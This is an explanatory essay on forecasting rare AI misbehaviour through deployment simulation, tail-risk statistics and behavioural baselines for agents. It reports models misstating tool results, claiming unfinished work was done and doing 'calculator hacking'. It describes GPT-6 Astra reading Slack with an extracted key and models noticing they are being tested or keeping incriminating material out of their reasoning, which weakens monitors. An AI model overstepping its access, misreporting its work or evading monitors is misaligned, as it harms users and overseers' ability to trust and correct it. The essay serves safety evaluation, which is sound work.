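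The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers made this forecast by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

These 13 cases come from three releases, and for two of those releases the researchers made the "forecasts" afterwards. Four of the cases are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the hard prompts got two right. The researchers also selected the 13 cases by how much the real rate changed, which nobody knows before release. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16, a much smaller lead.

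The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. The table below gives a selection from the GPT-5.4 study, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
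| Stating facts that its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result, in which the rate of false claims about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 across all the predictions. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by that factor.

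Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87.

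### What they got wrong

The researchers had made "nothing will change" one of the baselines that the simulation had to beat. They scored each forecast rate *p* by how improbable it made the real result, in which the grader flagged *K* of *N* replies:

*loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N*

A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than the loss from reusing the old model's rates. Overall, the study found no evidence that simulating the new model was better than copying the old model's numbers.

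This result came mostly from a few categories. The large error on untrue facts almost exactly offset the success on tool results, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues use this name for a model doing arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given a forecast that was too low by a factor of about three. A developer relying on the published forecast would have expected calculator hacking to fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate, but it roughly tripled.

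The simulation did better where rates changed more. Its forecast was closer than the old rate to the new model's actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues explain this by noting that many rates barely moved and that the simulation has a fixed bias, which shows up most when there is little change to detect. When the simulation forecasts a large change, the developer still has to decide whether to believe it before knowing whether the actual change will be large. OpenAI notes that occasional large errors make it hard to tell a real increase from a fault in the simulation.

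The simulation did better in the comparison with Challenging Prompts, but the result is not conclusive. The researchers used the results of earlier models to convert the test's scores into rates for the nine categories it covers. The simulation beat these estimates in six categories, and its lead in average loss had a p-value of 0.047. (A p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if neither method were really better.) But after seeing the real rates, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs, and correcting them made the simulation look worse against both baselines. They therefore say nobody should treat this result as confirmation. With the original March forecasts, the p-value was 0.13, and the simulation still did not beat the unchanged rates.

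The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their audit would have caught it before release. The behaviour was fairly common, so this is little evidence that the audit would catch subtler ones. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, but it would have missed any behaviour too rare to appear in the sample.

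### An unrealistic setting or different conversations?

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the researchers collected them. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had had with it. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any remaining gap between the simulation and real use had to come from the simulated environment. The difference between the two simulations showed the effect of using older conversations.

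Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000. The simulation gives 10 on the new model's own conversations and 8 on the old model's. The errors multiply:

*total error = environment error × conversation error = (40 / 10) × (10 / 8) = 5*

They can also offset each other. If the old conversations had given 20, the total error would have been only a factor of 2, even though the environment was just as unrealistic.

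For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. That would be good news, because a developer can fix its software more easily than it can control how people use a model. The paper does not include new ChatGPT forecasts to show that the fix worked.

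The error from changed conversations may be small partly because the models studied came out within about seven months of each other and did similar jobs. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. If a new model can run a user's email account for a week, people will ask it for things that no old conversation contains.

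Misbehaviour rates also change while a single model is in use. Williams and colleagues tracked GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 week by week and found that the rate for a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changing the model made more difference only for the categories with the largest swings. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during that time.

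The researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates of misbehaviour between 7 and 21 days after release, and they might have found different rates in another two-week period. This complicates any claim that a new model misbehaves more or less than the last one. The researchers based their forecasts on conversations from a long period of the old model's use, and they now think the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

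### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. Suppose the old model opened a log file and the new one decides to list the disk's contents. The developer has no record of what that command would have returned. The developer could let the new model run its commands on the real system, but an unreleased agent might delete files that the forecast was supposed to protect.

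OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- the original run, so that it could repeat a recorded result when the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
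- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a judge model the start of a run followed by two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that can't tell them apart will pick the simulated ending half the time. The judge picked it in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four.

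This is a big improvement, but it shows only that one judge could not tell the difference. The judge, the tool simulator and the agent in the original runs were all GPT-5.4, and the researchers had refined the simulator's instructions against the judge over eight rounds. As a more direct check, they replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself, and the resulting rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This supports the realism of the tools but does not test a forecast for a new model. The researchers did forecast GPT-5.5's rates, but the paper doesn't compare those forecasts with the rates observed after release.

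OpenAI nevertheless uses the method routinely. It replayed GPT-5.4 conversations before releasing GPT-5.5, and cautioned in the GPT-5.5 system card that such estimates reflect one point in time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the company's warnings about GPT-5.6 Sol came from deployment simulation. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though the absolute rate was low.

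For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past Codex tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor graded each run from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

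| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged at level 3 | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Runs flagged at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Runs whose reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Astra had less than half as many serious flags as Sol, and the gap is probably not due to sampling chance. The last row makes this gap harder to interpret. Only 0.76% of the original runs showed evaluation awareness, and Astra's rate was more than 12 times that, so the close match between simulation and real use that Williams and colleagues found in GPT-5.2's chats did not hold here. The judge model was also somewhat better at spotting these simulations, and misidentified them as the real run 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers the judge's error rate the better measure of realism because the original runs came from a mix of models.

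Imperfect tools may be part of the reason. According to one reply under a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models start to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. This happens in real use too, but a tool simulator that makes mistakes would presumably make it happen more often.

When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring only if Astra writes down its suspicions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control its reasoning trace better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, which could also hide misbehaviour from a monitor that reads those traces. The simulation is decent evidence that Astra oversteps less often than Sol on tasks like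 these. I am much less confident in 0.063% as a forecast of how often Astra will overstep in real use.

### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

The method depends on private conversations, which normally only the developer has. Williams and colleagues tried replacing them with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their conversations. They had each of three models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

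Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That range is wide, but it is narrow enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000. The old chats also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although the models in those chats had never done it. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader increased the average error only somewhat.

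The public data works least well for agent-related behaviour, such as lying about tools. This makes sense, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors in the agent-related categories at about 37 times those in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, most of which are agent-related, so the size of the gap is unclear.

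They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97, so ordinary chats may partly reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that both methods mostly pick up common failings such as making things up. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Switching to another OpenAI model as judge barely changed the order, but that doesn't rule out a bias the two judges share.

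An outsider can use WildChat to make a forecast but can't check it, because the real rates are private too. OpenAI's staff designed the method, supplied the conversations, ran the graders and measured the outcomes. They have openly reported results that count against them, but an independent replication would require another developer to publish forecasts for its own models and then the rates it observed. It is also unclear whether WildChat, which consists entirely of ChatGPT conversations, can predict the behaviour of other companies' models.

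## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Deployment simulation counts failures in replayed conversations, so it can't usefully estimate the rate of a failure that never appears in them. Any test that counts failures has this problem. Suppose a developer runs 1 million test conversations with an agent and it never wipes a disk. The agent may be incapable of wiping one, or it may do so too rarely for the test to show it.

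### What a clean test shows

If each conversation has the same probability *p* of failure, and one conversation has no effect on another, the probability that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean test less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the solution to

*(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05*

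Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 / n*

By the statistical rule of three, if 1 million conversations pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per million. At that rate, a billion conversations would still produce about 3,000 wiped disks.

Now suppose the true rate is one in 10 million. The chance that the test shows even one failure is

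*1 − (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 9.5%*

More than nine times in ten, the developer would see a clean result and release the agent. Over a billion conversations, the agent would then wipe about 100 disks.

### The limits of testing alone

Safety engineers faced this problem long before it arose for language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that people often require critical software to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. One of their examples was a claim that a commercial aircraft system has less than a 10<sup>−9</sup> chance of causing an accident per hour of flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion flight hours without an accident, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

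The argument runs as follows:

1. The system is acceptable only if its failure rate is below some very low value *p*.
2. The only evidence about that rate is a record of operation without failures.
3. The system and the way people use it stay the same, and each hour or mile is an independent trial.
4. A claim at 95% confidence therefore needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure.
5. Nobody can run that many trials before release.

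Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a developer would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected along the way. The lower the death rate, the longer this would take. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles without killing anyone, but human drivers would have been expected to cause only about 0.014 deaths over that distance.

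On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that such a fleet exists only after somebody has allowed large numbers of the cars onto the roads, and the calculation is meant to inform that decision. Regulators can see afterwards that most airliner types had few accidents, but they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

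A better objection is to the second premise, because engineers have other reasons besides testing to think a car or an aircraft is safe. Suppose their knowledge of a program leaves only two possibilities: a 90% chance that it fails once in a billion runs, and a 10% chance that a coding mistake makes it fail once in 1,000. A program with the mistake would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without failing. If the program passes all 3,000 runs, the probability of the mistake therefore falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The engineers can then be more than 99% sure that the program fails only once in a billion runs, which would take about 3 billion clean runs to show by testing alone.

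Most of that confidence came from the engineers' prior beliefs, though. A program that fails once in a million runs would almost certainly pass the same test, so they must have had some other reason to rule out that failure rate. Strigini accepts that prior evidence helps, but says that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand. In the aviation example, the flying done before certification added almost no support for the claim, and he and Littlewood found the other evidence too weak as well. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important in such arguments because uncertainty about them is unavoidable.

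For a language-model agent, this kind of knowledge covers only the program around the model. It can rule out failures that require a tool the agent doesn't have, but it can't show how often the agent will misuse the tools it has.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how close each conversation came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. If a tester samples one answer per query, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.0001 will probably look the same as one with a probability of zero.

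Most of the danger in use often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the average query reveals little about those. The highest values in a test are more informative. Among 1,000 queries, the highest value is roughly what one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly what one in 100 reaches. The top ten therefore show how quickly the danger rises as queries get rarer. The forecast assumes that this rise continues:

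1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate *S*(*ψ*), the fraction of all queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points by ordinary least squares: ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*.
4. For *n* queries in use, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score: *ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*. Then convert the score back to a probability.

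(Jones and colleagues print the last formula with a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from their equation for the line.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the Gumbel distribution, for which ln *S* is close to a straight line at the top end.

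The line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by a constant proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 reaches a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and one in 1,000 reaches 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
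|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The same line gives the fraction of queries above any chosen threshold. It also gives the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

*1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)*

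The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's 2024 Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and measured how often the model chose a misaligned option, such as gaining power, in multiple-choice questions. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolated from typical queries as well as extreme ones.

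The table gives the typical factor by which forecasts missed, converted from the average errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful answer | 50 | 250 |
| Fraction of harmful queries above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| At least one harmful answer (tests of 1,000) | 20 | 320 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
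| Fraction of instructions leading to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

In the row with a typical error of a factor of 50, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10, so a minority of very large misses pulled up the average. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

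Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which researchers can calculate without sampling answers, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5.

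The evidence covers extrapolation by up to about three orders of magnitude. A developer who tests 1 million queries and expects 10 billion would have to extrapolate by four. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, an unusual test set can also change its slope substantially.

### When the tail is not smooth

The line can also fail because the test didn't include the most dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) constructs an example in which a language model has to keep a password secret. Adversarial prompts, optimised by computer to extract the password, made up 0.32% of the total. A set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one, but a test of 44 usually contained none, so the line described only the ordinary prompts and the forecast was too low.

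This also happens with real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 open models they tested.

A developer can't fix this by always adding a safety margin, because forecasts of the toxicity and length of replies in WildChat were too high on average. This apparently happened because these scores level off near a ceiling while the line keeps rising. For another offensive-word score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

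Schwarzer and Niekum make forecasts more accurate by training the model to fit them. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. They also tried it on one kind of agent, a small network that steers through a grid with traps in about 0.15% of the layouts, and the error fell by a factor of 14. Training the same agent only to do better at its task reduced the error by a factor of 15. After the researchers statistically corrected both sets of forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold with the new method and 26-fold with task training.

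This kind of training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by behaving worse. In one version without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk. The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the method works on leading models.

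### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Another way to study rare failures is to make them more common in the test and then correct the estimate. In stratified sampling, the tester divides conversations into groups, tests the riskier groups more heavily, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of real use.

Suppose 1% of an agent's conversations involve deleting files, and one in 1,000 of those goes wrong. If nothing else ever goes wrong, the overall rate is one in 100,000. A random test of 10,000 conversations would contain about 100 deletions and would probably show no failure. If the tester instead picks 9,000 deletions and 1,000 other conversations, about nine will fail:

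*0.01 × (9 / 9,000) + 0.99 × (0 / 1,000) = 1 in 100,000*

The estimate is right, but the tester has to know from another source that the second group, conversations without deletions, is safe. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean conversations are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in that group, about 300 times the overall estimate.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to the model's own random choices. The tester samples answers from an altered model that fails more often, and multiplies each failure by a weight, the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

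*estimated failure rate = (1 / k) × sum over the failures of [ P<sub>original</sub>(answer) / P<sub>altered</sub>(answer) ]*

Here *k* is the number of answers sampled. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in five. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. With *k* = 500, the answer appears about 100 times, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. The answer would probably not have appeared in 500 samples from the original model.

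The method is unreliable if the altered model produces one kind of failure too rarely. Suppose there is a second harmful answer, which the original model also gives once in 10,000 attempts but the altered model gives only once in 100,000. The true rate is now 0.0002. The average estimate over many tests is correct, but a developer runs only one test. In 99.5% of tests, the second answer never appears and the estimate is half what it should be. In most of the others, it appears once, with a weight of 10, and the estimate is about 100 times too high.

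In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most predictable answer, but it complied with 74% at least once when each was tried 10,000 times with random sampling. The researchers also made altered versions of the models by adding a vector to their internal activity that made them less likely to refuse. Importance sampling using these versions gave estimates close to those from the 10,000 attempts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, although it requires access to the model's weights.

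Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered model to produce them. For particular word-pieces with probabilities of appearing between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

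In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only a model's replies, so they could study GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers in stages. If 10% of prompts produce answers longer than a first threshold, 10% of similar prompts that pass the first also pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of passing the third is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. An estimate took as few as 200 queries. But a program generated the prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

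None of these methods has yet produced a tail estimate for a language-model agent working with tools, though agents are the main motivation for Yang and colleagues' work. One obstacle is the length of the output, because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of all its word-pieces. If the altered model makes each of 1,000 pieces 1% less likely than the original does, the total weight is about 23,000. The tester also has to simulate how the tools and users would respond. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous.

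### Agents that interact and users who search

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. If 1,000 agents share files and messages, one bad message could make them all fail. A test of 1 million runs might then contain only 1,000 independent trials, one for each group of 1,000 agents, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000.

Even a correct failure rate is less informative when failures happen in clusters. At one failure in 10 million, a billion independent runs will nearly always produce between 70 and 130 failures. If failures come in batches of 1,000, the same rate gives about a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of at least 1,000. Testing agents one at a time would also miss any failure that requires several agents, such as the attack that hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out together in July 2026.

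Users can also break the assumptions, because some of them look for failures. A person who sends the same request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording the request finds failures much faster. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Once somebody publishes a wording that works, a query that used to be one in 100 million can quickly become common.

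Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt and that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum violated the second assumption in the password game by forecasting from only the mildest type of prompt, and the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training brought the error back down, but only when it used samples of the harsher prompts, which a developer may not have before release.

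Strigini grants that it is normally wrong to assume that a system and its use stay the same. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that would fail even under perfect conditions is certainly too optimistic. For the extreme-value forecasts, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line as new queries arrive. That would catch a gradual change in how people use a model, but a sudden change could cause failures before anyone refits the line.

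## What counts as normal behaviour

Measuring a system after release helps an operator only if there is something to compare the measurements with. A baseline is a description of normal behaviour used for this comparison. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from a stated baseline, whether or not it does harm. If a nightly backup usually takes one hour and tonight takes four, that is an anomaly, even if the only cause is that the company has more data.

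"Normal" can mean permitted, usual or appropriate, and an action can be normal in one sense and abnormal in another. An operator therefore has to choose a baseline before deciding whether an action is an anomaly.

### Five baselines and a payroll file

Suppose an agent in a company's finance department has spent months filing invoices. An accountant asks it to find out why September's travel expenses don't match the amounts the company repaid to staff. The company repays expenses along with salaries, so the agent opens the payroll file, which lists the repayments next to everyone's pay.

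| Baseline | What the operator compares the action with | In this case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the rules and permissions allow | The agent may open any file in the finance folder | Normal |
| History | What this system usually did before | It has never opened the payroll file | Anomaly |
| Peers | What similar systems do | The department's other agents open it every month | Normal |
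| Task | What this assignment calls for | The file contains the repayments | Normal |
| Competent person | What a skilled, careful person would do | An accountant would ask for a list of repayments without the salaries | Anomaly |

The specification is the easiest baseline to apply, because ordinary software can check a permission before the agent acts. But agents often receive more access than they need, according to nearly three quarters of respondents in a survey commissioned by the company Aembit and cited in ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

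A baseline built from an agent's own history requires only records, but it makes every new kind of work look suspicious. The finance agent had never opened the payroll file because nobody had asked it about repayments before. A new agent with no history can be compared with its peers, provided that they do similar work. MSSP Alert, describing a monitoring product from Exabeam, notes that each customer's agents behave differently, so generic thresholds create noise.

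For an agent, the task is often the most informative baseline. If the accountant had only asked the agent to file an invoice, its permissions, history and peers would be the same, but it would have had no reason to open the payroll file. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* also argues that the record shows that an agent opened a file, while the assignment helps explain why. But a person or another model has to read the assignment and judge what it requires. They may also need to judge several actions together. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by an Exabeam executive, warns that individually legitimate actions can be harmful in combination.

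Comparing the agent with a competent person shows that it needed the repayments but not the salaries, which the task baseline misses here. However, competent people disagree, and an agent can properly do things that would look strange in a person. The TechRadar article points out that an agent may work at 3 am or contact dozens of services within seconds. Few people would carry out an action the way an agent does, so it is more useful to ask whether a competent person would approve of it.

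Three of the five baselines make the payroll access look normal, but an operator shouldn't simply go with the majority. The access may differ from the agent's history only because the agent has a new kind of work. It also differs from what an accountant would do, which is a reason to give the agent a version of the file without salaries.

### What operators measure

The choice of baseline depends on the setting, and so do the quantities and the period that an operator should compare.

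| Setting | Quantities | Time window | What shifts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft or road vehicle | Speed, height or position in the lane, braking, engine readings, current mode | One phase of a journey, compared with the same phase of many others | Weight, weather, route, worn parts, software updates |
| Software service account | Systems contacted, login times, amount of data moved | Long enough to include daily, weekly and monthly routines | New schedules, software changes, month-end work |
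| A chat model's traffic | Topics, length of replies, refusals, rate of flagged replies | Weeks | New users, news events, changed instructions, a new model |
| Coding agent | Length of run, tool calls, files changed, questions, interruptions | One run, compared with similar runs over weeks or months | The user's skill, the project, tools, a new model |
| Group of agents | Messages, shared files, handovers of work, outside connections | The whole joint job | Number of agents, division of work, one agent's output becoming another's input |

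Engineers can write much of an aircraft's baseline in advance because they know the limits of its parts and the physics of flight. What counts as normal still depends on the phase of flight. Idle thrust is ordinary early in a descent, but on Asiana flight 214 it continued while the aircraft became dangerously slow near the ground. A road vehicle's surroundings vary more, so hard braking can be a fault on an empty road but correct when a child runs in front of the vehicle.

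A service account is an identity that software uses to log in to other systems, for instance to run a scheduled backup. Its past behaviour is usually a good baseline because the account does the same job repeatedly. The baseline still has to cover a long enough period. A healthcare security leader told Help Net Security that some authorised people use a system several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. If the baseline covers only the last 90 days, their return looks like an intrusion.

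An agent can disappear before it has any history to show what is normal for it. A software company's security chief told Help Net Security that it is hard to audit AI activity that lasts only 30 seconds on a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The security team may see the network traffic without being able to tell which agent produced it.

An operator can learn little from one odd conversation with a chat model, so the baseline is usually a set of rates measured across many conversations. Those rates move even when the model doesn't change, as they did in OpenAI's weekly figures for ChatGPT, so a single week makes a weak baseline.

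An operator running a group of agents needs a baseline for each agent and for how work passes between them. Few companies have the necessary records. In a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of a security vendor, 77% said their agents chained actions across other agents and tools in sequences that no single team had designed. According to ITPro, only 12.5% could consistently trace the full path from an instruction to its result.

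### Ordinary agent use in figures

The most detailed public figures on ordinary agent use concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 to early 2026 and divides each session into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and reports that a typical session had about four turns.

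| Measure | Figure | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the median turn | About 45 seconds | Between 40 and 55 seconds over several months |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025 |
| Agent's actions per instruction | About 10 on average | About 5 for novices and 12 for experts, sometimes over 100 |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% for new users | About 9% for more experienced users |
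| Sessions in which the user let every action go ahead without approval | About 20% for newer users | Over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them |

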